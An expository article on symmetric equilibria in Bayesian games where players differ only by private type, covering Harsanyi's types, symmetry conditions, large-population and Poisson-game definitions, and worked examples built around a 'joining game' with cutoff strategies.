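# Symmetric equilibria in games where players differ only by private type

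## What is a game in which players differ only by private type?

A symmetric Bayesian game is a model in which players face the same rules, options and possible payoffs, and differ only in something each knows privately, called the player's type. A type may be a firm's production cost, the value a bidder places on a painting, or a depositor's need for cash. Sealed-bid auctions and decisions to enter a market often take this form. The usual way to analyse such a game is to look for a symmetric equilibrium, which is a single rule for choosing an action based on one's type that each player would want to follow if all the others did. The theory rests on John Nash's definition of equilibrium, from around 1950, and John Harsanyi's treatment of private information, published in 1967 and 1968.

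### Actions, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of actions the players might take. This number measures how much the player wants the outcome, and a player who faces uncertainty tries to maximize its expected value.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, studied games in which each participant acts alone, without communicating or forming coalitions. In such a game, a pure strategy is a choice of action, while a mixed strategy attaches a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash also showed that a list of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is among that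 player's best actions against the others. In rock-paper-scissors, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each action with probability one third, because all three actions then have the same expected payoff.

This definition assumes that the players know one another's payoffs. But a bidder in a sealed-bid auction usually does not know what a painting is worth to a rival, and a firm seldom knows its competitor's costs.

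### Types and the common prior

This kind of ignorance seems to lead to an endless regress. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since that belief affects firm 2's price, and so on.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced the whole chain of beliefs with one probability distribution, called the prior. Each player has a type, which sums up everything the player privately knows that bears on payoffs or beliefs. Chance draws every player's type from the prior. All players know the prior but see only their own type, just as card players know the deck but see only their own hand. A player's belief about the others is the prior conditional on that player's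 own type, and further layers of belief need no separate treatment.

In a game with types, a pure strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every type the player might have, so a bidder with two possible values and three possible bids has nine pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every type. In both cases, the rule has to cover types the player turns out not to have, because the other players don't know the player's type and must consider what each type would do.

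One can judge such a rule either before the player learns their type (ex ante) or afterwards (interim). For example, suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each values the object at 4 or 10 with equal probability, independently of the other. One bidder follows the rule "bid 3 with value 4, bid 6 with value 10", while the rival bids 2 with value 4 and 5 with value 10. With value 4, the first bidder wins half the time and gains 1 when they win, so their expected payoff is 0.5. With value 10, they always win and gain 4. These are the interim payoffs, and their average, 2.25, is the ex ante payoff.

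Changing the bid for value 4 doesn't affect the payoff for value 10, so any improvement for one type also raises the average. A rule is therefore best ex ante exactly when it is best for each type. Reny (2011) states the general version in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, where the rule may fail to be best only on a set of types with probability zero. But Harsanyi cautioned against working with ex ante payoffs alone, because solution concepts other than equilibrium can then give odd results.

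Few theorists believe that players really pass through an ex ante stage, in which they have no cost or taste until a lottery assigns them one. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls this stage a metaphor and treats it as if it had occurred for the purpose of finding equilibria. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, also describe it as a fiction, but they analyse games with infinitely many states in which outcomes can differ before and after players learn their types. In one example, players who cannot agree to trade ex ante will agree to it once they know their types.

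The common prior is a more serious assumption. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* distinguishes consistent games, in which a single prior can generate all the players' beliefs, from inconsistent games, in which no such prior exists. Two firms that have seen the same market data and still hold incompatible views about each other may be playing an inconsistent game. Some papers drop the assumption, such as *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025), but most work on the existence of equilibrium keeps it. Symmetric games as defined below have a common prior by construction.

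### When is such a game symmetric?

Nothing so far requires the players to resemble one another. Harsanyi's model allows each of them a separate set of types, a separate set of actions and a separate payoff function. Reny gives four conditions that remove these differences, and they must hold for every permutation of the players' names:

1. All players have the same set of possible types.
2. All players have the same set of actions.
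3. The prior does not change when the names are permuted. With two players, the pair of types (s, t) is as likely as the pair (t, s).
4. Payoffs permute with the players. If two players exchange both their types and their actions, they exchange payoffs as well: u₁(a, b; s, t) = u₂(b, a; t, s), where a and b are the actions of players 1 and 2, and s and t are their types.

Reny also requires the players to rank types and actions in the same order, which matters only for whether higher types take higher actions.

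When there are more than two players, it matters that condition 4 covers every permutation. Suppose three factories sit around a circular lake whose current carries each factory's waste to the next one downstream. The game looks the same from every factory, and moving all three names one place round changes nothing. But if only factories 1 and 2 swap places, each factory has a new upstream neighbour, so condition 4 fails. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games* (2018) applies the same strict standard to games without types, so a player's payoff may depend on what the others choose but not on which of them chooses it.

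A first-price auction can satisfy all four conditions. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) describes the rules: bidders submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins and pays that bid, and the losers get zero. Suppose every bidder's value is drawn independently from the same distribution on [0, 1], every bidder may bid any amount in [0, 1], and a fair lottery settles ties. All bidders then have the same type set and the same action set. The prior treats them alike, and a bidder's payoff depends on their own value and on the bids, not on which bidder they are. If bidder 1 instead wins all ties, condition 4 fails.

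Trade between a buyer and a seller does not meet the definition, even when both have the same type distribution and can name the same prices. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and each player names a price in [0, 1]. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Conditions 1 to 3 hold. Suppose the buyer has value 0.9 and offers 0.7, while the seller has cost 0.2 and asks 0.3. They trade at 0.5, so the buyer gains 0.4 and the seller gains 0.3. If they exchange types and actions, the buyer has value 0.2 and offers 0.3, while the seller has cost 0.9 and asks 0.7. They don't trade, and both get zero. Condition 4 would require the buyer to get 0.3 and the seller 0.4. It fails because the players also differ by role, which is public and fixed from the start.

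Modellers can restore symmetry by letting chance assign the roles and counting the role as part of the type. Kono, writing on symmetric two-player Bayesian games, lists "owner or intruder" among the possible types, next to large and small size. The buyer above would then have the type "buyer with value 0.9", which either player could have drawn. This is legitimate, but it makes symmetry a weak restriction, since buyers and sellers can follow the same rule and still act quite differently.

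### A few players or a large population

The same mathematics has two interpretations. In the first, chance draws a type for each of a few players, and a strategy is one player's plan for every type they might have had. In the second, a large population contains every type in fixed proportions, and a strategy describes what people of each type actually do. For example, if the prior puts probability one third on low costs, a third of the population has low costs.

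Harsanyi offered a version of the population picture in which a lottery picks the actual players from hypothetical populations of candidates with different types. Reinhard Selten suggested a variant to him with a separate player for each type of each original player, so a game for two players with three types each becomes a game for six. All of them choose actions, and a lottery then decides whose choices count. Hartline and colleagues use this construction to model online advertising auctions, where the set of bidders changes slightly from one auction to the next. In each round, chance draws one bidder from each population, and everyone else gets a payoff of zero.

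In these versions a small group still plays each round, so chance affects who the participants play with. Hellwig (2022), in *Incomplete-information games in large populations with anonymity*, studies games in which the entire population acts at once. A player's payoff in these games depends on the others' actions only through the share of the population taking each action, and no individual can noticeably change those shares. When the proportions of types are fixed and everyone of the same type acts alike, the shares are not random.

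The population interpretation of equilibrium is older than the concept of types. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace it to the last pages of Nash's doctoral thesis, which contain both a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium and one based on rational prediction. Neither appears in anything else Nash published. Under the mass-action interpretation, a population can play a mixed strategy without any individual randomizing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a third of the population can always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors. However, *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) reports that when the populations are finite, some equilibria of the underlying game have no mass-action counterpart.

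### What one type reveals about the others

Types are independent if learning your own type gives you no information about anyone else's. Symmetry does not require independence. Suppose two firms each have either low or high costs. One prior puts probability 0.25 on each of the four combinations, so a low-cost firm believes with probability 0.5 that its rival also has low costs. Another prior puts 0.4 on "both low", 0.4 on "both high" and 0.1 on each of the mixed pairs, perhaps because both firms buy the same fuel. Each firm still has low costs with probability 0.5, but a low-cost firm now believes with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 that its rival does too. Both priors satisfy condition 3, and types that satisfy it are called exchangeable. Under the second prior, the types can no longer be pictured as draws from a population with fixed proportions, because the proportions themselves are uncertain.

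Games also differ in whether other people's types matter directly to a player. With private values, a player's payoff depends only on everyone's actions and the player's own type, so other players' types matter only because they affect what those players do. With common values, another player's type also gives information about what the player's own options are worth. Hellwig illustrates the difference with bank runs. In Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, depositors care about their own need for cash and worry about others only because too many early withdrawals may break the bank. In Goldstein and Pauzner's 2005 model, depositors also fear that the bank's assets have done badly and that others know more about those assets.

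Correlation and common values often occur together, but neither implies the other. Hellwig notes that Diamond and Dybvig's model keeps private values even in the version where the total need for cash is random. When values are private and the game is symmetric, permuting the other players' names cannot change a player's payoff, so others' actions can affect it only through the number of them taking each action. Such payoffs are called anonymous.

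### The joining game

The running example is the following game. Each of n players privately learns a cost c, drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. They then simultaneously choose whether to join or stay out. A player who stays out gets zero, and one who joins gets v(x) − c, where x is the share of the other n − 1 players who join and v is a function that everyone knows. In the large-population version, the costs are spread evenly over [0, 1], and x is the share of the population that joins.

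The function v can rise or fall with x. It rises if joining means signing up to a messaging service, which is worth more when more people use it, and falls if joining means taking a boat out to a crowded fishing ground. If a player with cost 0.3 joins along with three of the four other players, then x = 0.75. If v(x) = x, the player gets 0.45. If v(x) = 1 − x, the player gets −0.05 and would have done better to stay out.

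The game satisfies all four conditions, since all players draw their costs from the same distribution and have the same two actions, and payoffs are anonymous, meaning that they do not depend on players' names. Types are independent and values are private. A player deciding whether to join knows c but not x, so they must compare the expected value of v(x) with c.

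## What exactly is a symmetric equilibrium, and why look for one?

A player in the joining game can't work out the expected value of v(x) without some idea of how the others behave. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone expects the others to follow the same rule, which makes the calculation possible. Game theorists have defined the idea precisely in several ways, with one definition suited to a fixed number of players and two suited to large populations. These definitions differ on whether players of the same type may act differently.

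### The definition for a fixed number of players

Let s be a strategy, and let s(a | t) be the probability with which a player of type t takes action a. Suppose everyone else uses s. The interim payoff of action a to a player of type t is then

U(a, t; s) = E[u(a, others' actions; t, others' types) | t],

where the others' types follow the prior conditional on t, and their actions follow s. The strategy s is a symmetric equilibrium if, for almost every type t, every action with s(a | t) > 0 maximizes U(a, t; s).

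U needs no subscript for the player because it is the same function for everyone in a symmetric game. This symmetry makes it much easier to look for an equilibrium. In general, an equilibrium of a five-player game consists of five rules, each of which must be a best response to the other four. A symmetric equilibrium consists of a single rule that is a best response when the other four players also use it.

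In the joining game with v(x) = 1 − x, the rule "join if your cost is at most 1/2" is a symmetric equilibrium. If the other players follow it, each joins with probability 1/2, so the expected share of joiners is 1/2, and so is the expected value of v(x). A player with cost c therefore expects 1/2 − c from joining, which is positive for costs below 1/2 and negative for costs above it, so that player does best by following the rule too.

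It is not the best rule for the group, however, as equilibrium only requires that no player gains by deviating alone. When everyone uses it, the average payoff is 1/8. If everyone joined only with costs up to 1/3, the average would be 1/6, because the joiners would crowd each other less. But that rule is not an equilibrium, because v(x) would average 2/3 and a player with cost 1/2 could gain 1/6 by breaking the rule and joining.

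### Two definitions for a large population

Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, study a population in which a player's type is simply their payoff function. A strategy σ gives, for each type, the proportions of that type taking each action. Averaging these proportions over all types gives the population state, E(σ). For any population state x, B(x) is the strategy under which each type plays its best response to x. An equilibrium is a strategy σ* with

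σ* = B(E(σ*)).

A symmetric equilibrium strategy produces certain action shares and is the best response to those shares. In the joining game, the rule "join if your cost is at most 1/2" leads half the population to join. This makes v(x) equal to 1/2, so the types that want to join are those with costs below 1/2.

This is close to the definition for a fixed number of players, except that the share of joiners is now certain instead of random. When v is a straight line, the expected value of v(x) equals v at the expected share, so both definitions give the same cutoff for any number of players. If v curves, the two cutoffs generally differ.

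Ely and Sandholm track the whole strategy, not just the population state, because economists often need to know more than the share of players taking each action. For example, to tell whether the bidder who values the object most will win an auction, one needs to know which types place which bids, not just the distribution of bids.

Andreu Mas-Colell took a different route. In 1973, David Schmeidler had analysed games with a continuum of players, each with a separate identity, where a strategy gives an action to each individual. Mas-Colell removed the identities in *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) and described both the game and its equilibrium as probability distributions. Khan and Sun (1987), in *On Symmetric Cournot-Nash Equilibrium Distributions in a Finite-Action, Atomless Game*, restate the definitions. A game is a distribution μ over payoff functions u(a, x), where a is the player's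 own action and x is the population state. An equilibrium distribution is a joint distribution τ over actions and payoff functions with two properties:

1. The distribution of payoff functions under τ is μ.
2. τ gives probability 1 to the pairs (a, u) in which a is a best action for a player with payoff function u, when the population state is the distribution of actions under τ.

The equilibrium distribution is symmetric if there is also a function h from payoff functions to actions such that τ gives probability 1 to the pairs (h(u), u). These pairs form the graph of h, so all the weight lies on that graph. (For technical reasons, h must be measurable.)

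In the joining game, each cost c corresponds to one payoff function. The equilibrium above is then a distribution that pairs costs below 1/2 with joining and costs above 1/2 with staying out, and h is the cutoff rule.

In *Large Distributional Games with Traits*, Khan, Rath and colleagues quote Mas-Colell's complaint that a fixed representation of the game is "a sort of straightjacket" that creates measurability problems with no economic substance. Without it, he could prove quite easily that equilibria exist. But dropping it also loses detail. As Carmona (2005) points out in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, an equilibrium distribution gives only the fraction of players with a certain characteristic who take a certain action, and doesn't identify which individuals they are.

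A strategy and the distribution of types together determine a joint distribution of types and actions. Conversely, conditioning a joint distribution on each type recovers a strategy, which may be mixed. Milchtaich shows in *Random-Player Games* that this strategy is essentially unique for a broad class of games. Mas-Colell's equilibrium distributions are therefore Ely and Sandholm's equilibria in another form, provided that players of the same type may take different actions when several are best for them. Mas-Colell's symmetric equilibrium distributions are those in which, for almost every type, all players of that type take the same action.

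### Same rule or same action?

"Symmetric" can thus mean that all players use the same rule, or that each type takes a single action. The second is a stronger demand, as a joining game with only three possible costs shows. Suppose one third of a large population has cost 0.2, one third has cost 0.5 and one third has cost 0.8, and again v(x) = 1 − x. The following joint distribution is an equilibrium:

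| Cost | Share who join | Share who stay out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 | −0.3 |
| All | 1/2 | 1/2 | |

Half the population joins, so v(x) = 0.5. Players with cost 0.2 want to join, players with cost 0.8 want to stay out, and players with cost 0.5 are indifferent. The distribution puts all its weight on best actions, as Mas-Colell requires. But it is not symmetric in Mas-Colell's sense, because h would have to assign both actions to the cost 0.5.

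This game has no equilibrium that is symmetric in that sense. If all the players with cost 0.5 joined, v(x) would fall to 1/3 and each of them would lose 1/6. If they all stayed out, v(x) would rise to 2/3 and each of them would miss a gain of 1/6. The game does have a symmetric equilibrium in the weaker sense. The rule "join with cost 0.2, toss a coin with cost 0.5, stay out with cost 0.8" is a best response to itself, and because v is a straight line, this holds for any number of players.

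The table has two possible explanations. Every player with cost 0.5 might toss a coin to decide whether to join, or half of them might always join while the other half never do. Sun, Sun and Yu (*Type-Symmetric Randomized Equilibrium*, preliminary draft, 2016) argue that the first explanation is more general. They prove that every equilibrium distribution can arise from players of the same type randomizing in the same way. Some equilibrium distributions can arise only this way.

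In their example, there is one player for each number i between 0 and 1. Each player picks a number a in the same range and receives a payoff of −a²(a − i)². Player i's best choices are 0 and i, which both give a payoff of zero. In one equilibrium distribution, half of each type plays 0 and half plays i. But each type has only one player, who can't be split between two actions, and Sun and colleagues show that no assignment of a single action to each player reproduces the distribution. Each player can still randomize by tossing a coin to choose between 0 and i.

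Whether the distinction matters depends on how many players are indifferent. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) states the equilibrium condition type by type. Almost everyone of each type takes a best response, and an indifferent type can divide itself among its best responses in any way. In the table, the population state determines that division, since players with cost 0.5 are indifferent only if exactly half of them join.

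Ely and Sandholm assume that at every population state, the types with more than one best action have probability zero. Every equilibrium is therefore pure, apart from a negligible set of types. The joining game with costs spread evenly over [0, 1] satisfies this condition because, at any x, only players with cost exactly v(x) are indifferent. The three-cost version violates it because a third of the population is indifferent when x = 1/2. Khan and Sun prove a related result, also relevant to pure strategies, about converting equilibrium distributions into symmetric ones.

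"Symmetric equilibrium" usually has the weaker meaning in games with a fixed number of players, but it has the stronger one in work that follows Mas-Colell on large populations.

### Why expect everyone to use the same rule?

Players who can't tell each other apart have no basis for taking different roles, which is a better reason to expect them to follow the same rule than the convenience of solving for one rule instead of many. Suppose several strangers are each deciding whether to take a boat out to the same fishing ground. They can't use the plan "player 1 goes and player 2 stays at home" unless they know which of them is player 1. If they can't communicate and have no shared history, each stranger's behaviour can systematically depend only on what they privately know, which is their type.

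The argument is stronger when nobody knows how many players there are. Roger Myerson developed a theory of such games in the 1990s. Zeng (2025), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, quotes Myerson's remark that "population uncertainty forces us to treat players symmetrically" and applies it to auctions with an unknown number of buyers. In Milchtaich's random-player games, which include Myerson's as a special case, both the number of players and their types are random. The model has no fixed list of players, so a strategy profile assigns behaviour to types from the start.

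In these games, being a player is itself evidence about how many players there are. Milchtaich gives an example in which there is either one player or a million identical players, with equal probability. Each player should put the odds at a million to one that they are not alone, rather than believe with probability 1/2 that they are. If the lottery were repeated many times, almost everyone who ever played would be in a game with a million players.

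Zeng gives the general formula for games in which all players have the same beliefs about the number and types of the others. Let γₙ be the probability that the game has n players, and λ the expected number of players. A player should believe that the game has n players, including themselves, with probability nγₙ/λ. In the example, λ is 500,000.5, so a player should believe that there are a million players with probability 500,000/500,000.5, or about 0.999999.

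An especially simple case is the Poisson game, in which the number of players of each type follows a Poisson distribution, independently of the numbers of other types. This distribution is a good approximation when many potential participants each turn up independently with a small probability. In a Poisson game, a player's belief about the number of other players is the same as an outsider's belief about the total number, so being in the game gives a player no information about how many others are in it. Myerson called this property environmental equivalence. *Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (Myerson, 1998) shows that only Poisson games have both this property and independence between the numbers of players taking each action.

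For example, suppose the number of fishing crews has a Poisson distribution with mean 4, and their costs are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. A crew with cost c that goes out gets (1/2)ᵏ − c, where k is the number of other crews that go out, so each extra boat halves the catch. If every crew goes out when its cost is at most q, then k has a Poisson distribution with mean 4q, and the expected value of (1/2)ᵏ is e^(−2q). A crew with cost q is indifferent between going out and staying home if q = e^(−2q), which gives q ≈ 0.43. "Go out if your cost is at most 0.43" is therefore a symmetric equilibrium, and a crew can follow it without knowing how many others there are.

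A modeller who lists potential players as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets chance decide which of them take part, cannot always treat them symmetrically. Milchtaich shows that if the number of participants has no upper limit, as in a Poisson game, no choice of probabilities gives all the listed players the same beliefs about how many others are taking part. Their beliefs would then depend on their names, even if the players were identical in every other respect.

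### Can identical players settle into different roles?

One objection to focusing on symmetric equilibria is that real players can often tell each other apart, and so can take different roles. Suppose two crews in the same village both have a cost of 0.5, and going out is worth 1 before costs to a crew that goes alone and 0 if both go. In the symmetric equilibrium, each crew goes with probability 1/2 and gets zero on average. But it is also an equilibrium for one crew always to go and the other never to. The first then gets 0.5 and the second gets zero, so the first does better than in the symmetric equilibrium and the second does no worse. After a few seasons, the crews might well settle into this arrangement, even though their boats and costs are the same.

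One reply is that something must distinguish them, if only their history, and the modeller should include it in the type. Milchtaich allows a type to be either a list of attributes that several players may share or a label for one particular potential player. If it is a label, "the first crew goes and the second stays" is a rule from types to actions. The equilibrium then counts as symmetric, but symmetry rules out almost nothing, as happened when "buyer" and "seller" counted as types in the trade example. Symmetry is a meaningful restriction only if the types include no more than the players can observe and use.

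Many observable differences would also not help the players to take up roles. Myerson proves that splitting a type without affecting payoffs leaves the equilibria of a Poisson game unchanged. Suppose an average of four crews have a cost at which they are indifferent, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to go out. The number of these crews that go out then has a Poisson distribution with mean 2. Now suppose they use the colour of their boats instead of a coin. Each boat is equally likely to be red or blue, and only crews with red boats go out. The number that go out still has a Poisson distribution with mean 2, so no crew's incentives change.

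The two village crews can do better than this only because one stays when the other goes. Independent marks such as boat colours can't achieve that, since both boats might be red. The crews need a distinction that always gives them opposite roles, such as which arrived first, and both have to recognize it.

*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves a limit result for games with named players who seldom take part. Each player takes part with some probability and may use a personal strategy, so players of the same type can behave differently. The theorem lets the number of players grow and each one's chance of taking part shrink towards zero, while the expected number of participants of each type approaches a fixed level. If payoffs are bounded, the average numbers of players of each type taking each action can only converge to values from an equilibrium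 of a Poisson game, where behaviour depends on type alone. Players of the same type may still behave differently, but nobody meets the same people often enough for those differences to matter.

The case for symmetry rests more on anonymity than on identical payoffs. It is strong for drivers on a motorway or bidders in an online auction, who rarely know whom they are facing. It is much weaker for three airlines that compete on the same routes year after year. An analyst who considered only symmetric equilibria could easily miss the one the airlines are playing.

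## How does each type's best response lead to the equilibrium?

In the joining game, a player's best action at a given cost depends on the other players only through how many of them join, and doesn't depend on what the player would do at a different cost. We can therefore find an equilibrium by solving one equation in one unknown. Comparing all possible strategies would be impossible, since each one assigns an action to every cost between 0 and 1. The first-price auction is harder because bids can take any value in an interval, but the same approach leads to a differential equation with a simple solution.

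### A separate problem for each type

Suppose everyone else uses the strategy s, and consider a player who follows a pure rule r. With type t, this player has the interim payoff U(r(t), t; s), so their ex ante payoff is

E[U(r(t), t; s)].

Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) derives this from the law of iterated expectations, averaging first over the other players' types and then over the player's own.

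If some types switch to a better action, their payoffs rise and the other types' payoffs stay the same, as in the earlier example of a bidder with two possible values. This raises the average payoff if those types have positive probability, so a rule is a best response exactly when it gives almost every type an optimal action.

With ten possible costs, the joining game has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies, but comparing joining with staying out once for each cost is enough to find the best one. Mixed strategies can't improve on it, because the expected payoff from randomizing over actions is an average of their payoffs. With finitely many actions, every type has at least one pure best response, as *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization* (2021) notes for two-player games.

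An ex ante equilibrium requires a best response from almost every type, which is weaker than requiring one from every type when there is a continuum of types. In the joining game with v(x) = 1 − x, the rule "join if your cost is at most 1/2 or exactly 0.9" has the same ex ante payoff as the ordinary cutoff rule, because a cost of exactly 0.9 has probability zero. But a player with that cost would lose 0.4 by joining. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, calls ex ante equilibria that differ only in this way spurious, and avoids them by requiring every type to choose a best action. The two definitions agree when every type has positive probability.

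When types are independent, one can replace equilibrium strategies that are optimal for almost every type with strategies that are optimal for every type, without disturbing the equilibrium. *Auctions with Contract Design* (2026) uses this step in its proof that an equilibrium exists. The replacement changes bids only for a set of types with total probability zero, so every bidder still faces the same distribution of rival bids and the new bids are still best responses. This could fail with correlated types, because a bidder whose type is in that set might be certain that a rival's type is too.

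The problem can split up by type even when players don't maximize an expected value. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for players who minimize a measure of risk. The measure that combines the risks of a player's different types must be strictly monotonic, which means that reducing the loss of some types, without increasing that of any others, always reduces the overall risk. Judging a rule by its worst-off type violates this condition. Suppose the others in the joining game use the cutoff 1/2. The worst-off type gets zero under both the cutoff rule and the rule "never join", so the two rules are equally good by this standard, even though a player with cost 0.1 gives up 0.4 by never joining.

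### From strategies to shares

Each type's problem still depends on the others' strategy. Anonymous payoffs simplify this dependence because only the number of others taking each action matters. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with five players and three actions. A general payoff function for one player has 3⁵ = 243 entries, but an anonymous one has only 45, because for each of the player's own three actions, the other four players can divide among the actions in 15 ways.

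In a large population, the numbers become shares, and together the shares make up the population state. With two actions, the state is a single number x, and with k actions it takes k − 1 numbers, since the shares add up to 1. The state leaves out who does what. For example, these three rules all lead half the population to join when costs are uniform:

- Join if your cost is at most 1/2.
- Join if your cost is at least 1/2.
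- Toss a coin, whatever your cost.

A player in the joining game has no reason to care which of these strategies the others use, because joining is worth v(1/2) in each case.

In some games, however, it matters who joins. Suppose joining means entering a mutual insurance pool whose members share their claims equally, and a player's type is the size of their expected claims. A pool made up of the half of the population with lower expected claims is better to join than one made up of the other half, even though x = 1/2 in both cases. The state must then record how each type behaves. The classical population game in *Dynamic population games* (Elokda, Censi and Bolognani, 2021) has such a state, which lists how many members of each group take each action. In *Regularized Bayesian Best Response Learning in Finite Games*, Mukherjee and Roy (2023) let payoffs depend on the whole strategy and treat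 games in which only the overall shares matter as a special case. The earlier joining game and the games of Ely and Sandholm belong to this special case.

With only a few players, the share who join is random, but a few probabilities still summarize the strategy. If types are independent, each of the other players takes action a with the same probability, the average of s(a | t) over all types. In a five-player joining game where each player joins with probability q, the number of others who join has a binomial distribution with four trials and success probability q. A player who knows q can calculate the expected value of v(x) without knowing the strategy that produced q. If types are correlated, different types have different beliefs about how many others will join, so a single q is not enough.

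### The loop through the population state

The search for an equilibrium now consists of three steps:

1. Start with a strategy and find the population state it produces.
2. Find each type's best response to that state.
3. Combine these best responses into a new strategy.

A strategy is an equilibrium if each type's best response to the state it produces is to keep following that strategy. This is the condition σ* = B(E(σ*)) from the definition for large populations, where E turns a strategy into a state and B turns a state into a strategy.

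One can also enter the loop at the second step, with a state instead of a strategy. The best response to x is B(x), which produces the state E(B(x)). An equilibrium state is one that reproduces itself:

x* = E(B(x*)).

Ely and Sandholm prove that equilibrium strategies and equilibrium states correspond one to one, provided ties in best responses have probability zero. Suppose x* reproduces itself, meaning E(B(x*)) = x*, and let σ* = B(x*). Then σ* produces the state x* and is the best response to it, so σ* is an equilibrium. Two different equilibria can't produce the same state, because each would have to be the only best response to it. One can therefore search for an equilibrium among states, which are short lists of shares, and then apply B once to recover the strategy.

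The correspondence holds only at equilibrium. Of the three rules above that lead half the population to join, only the first is an equilibrium when v(x) = 1 − x. The other two produce the same state, but some of the people who join would do better by staying out.

Repeating the best-response loop does not reliably lead to the fixed point. Suppose everyone starts with the rule "join if your cost is at most 0.2". Then x = 0.2 and joining is worth 0.8, so the best response is to join with any cost up to 0.8. But then x = 0.8 and joining is worth only 0.2, so the best response is the original rule. The loop alternates between these two rules forever and never reaches the equilibrium at 1/2. Players who adjust more gradually may reach it, but solving the equation for x* is a simpler way to find it.

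### When can one ignore ties?

The argument above relied on Ely and Sandholm's assumption that ties have probability zero at every state. They also give conditions that guarantee this. One applies when all players share the same basic payoffs, but each player has a personal bonus or penalty for each action. A player is then indifferent between two actions only if the difference in the player's bonuses exactly cancels the difference in basic payoffs. If the differences in bonuses have a bounded density, any exact value has probability zero, so the probability that a player is indifferent is also zero.

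The joining game fits this pattern because v(x) is the basic payoff from joining and the cost is a personal penalty for joining. Its best responses are cutoff rules. *Pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium for Bayesian games with multidimensional vector Types* (2023) finds that a best response in its two-action games is always a threshold strategy. Types on one side of the threshold take one action, types on the other side take the other, and only types at the threshold may mix.

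A continuous distribution of types rules out ties only if types also affect the comparison between actions. If everyone had to pay their cost whether or not they joined, the cost would cancel out of that comparison, and either everybody or nobody would be indifferent.

If ties have positive probability, a pair of inequalities replaces the equation for the state. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* states that the share of players taking an action must be at least the share for whom it is the only best response, and at most the share for whom it is one of the best responses. In the earlier joining game, a third of the population has cost 0.2, a third has cost 0.5 and a third has cost 0.8. At x = 1/2, joining is worth 0.5, so one third of the population strictly prefers to join and two thirds are willing to. Since 1/2 lies between these shares, it is an equilibrium state. At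 x = 0.6, joining is worth 0.4, so only one third is willing to join, and 0.6 therefore can't be an equilibrium state.

Another way to deal with ties is to smooth them out. Mukherjee and Roy alter the payoffs slightly so that every type has a single best response, which may be mixed. They show that, under suitable conditions, the equilibria of the altered game approximate those of the original as the alteration shrinks. In the best-known version, called logit, a player with cost c joins with probability

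1 / (1 + e^(−(v(x) − c)/η)),

where η > 0 measures the size of the alteration. In the three-cost game with η = 0.1, x = 1/2 is again an equilibrium state. Players with cost 0.2 join with probability 0.95, those with cost 0.5 with probability 0.5, and those with cost 0.8 with probability 0.05. As η falls towards zero, the first probability approaches 1 and the last approaches 0, but the middle one stays at 0.5. The limit is the equilibrium in which players with cost 0.5 toss a coin.

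Equilibria that depend on ties are also fragile. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, ask whether a prediction would still be a best response if the population state differed slightly from the one reported. Suppose every fishing crew has a cost of 0.5 and, in equilibrium, half of them go out. If the true share is 0.51, going out is worth only 0.49, and every crew strictly prefers to stay at home. Sun and Guo show that when payoffs are linear in the state, mixed equilibria fail this test except in special cases. A spread of costs greatly reduces the problem. If costs are uniform on [0, 1], the same error changes the best response only for crews with costs between 0.49 and 0.5, one per cent of the population.

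### Solving the joining game

Let F(c) be the share of the population with costs of at most c, and suppose that F is continuous. At the state x, joining is worth v(x), so players join if their cost is at most v(x). The share of players who do so is F(v(x)). The state reproduces itself if

x = F(v(x)).

If joining gets less attractive as more people join, with v(x) = 1 − x, the equilibrium condition becomes x = F(1 − x). As x increases, the left side rises while the right side falls or stays constant, so the equation has exactly one solution. If costs are uniform on [0, 1], then F(c) = c and the equation is x = 1 − x. Half the population joins, and the cutoff is v(1/2) = 1/2.

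The same method works for other distributions of costs:

| Costs | Equation | Share who join | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low, F(c) = √c | x = √(1 − x) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Uniform, F(c) = c | x = 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly high, F(c) = c² | x = (1 − x)² | 0.38 | 0.62 |

A player with cost 0.45 joins if costs are uniformly distributed but stays out if costs are mostly low, because more of the other players would then join and compete with them.

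This feedback also dampens the effect of a policy. Suppose costs are uniform and the government pays each joiner a subsidy of 0.2. If the share of joiners stayed at 1/2, the cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. But the extra joiners make joining less valuable, so the cutoff rises only to 0.6, the solution to x = 1 − x + 0.2. Crowding cancels half of the subsidy's direct effect.

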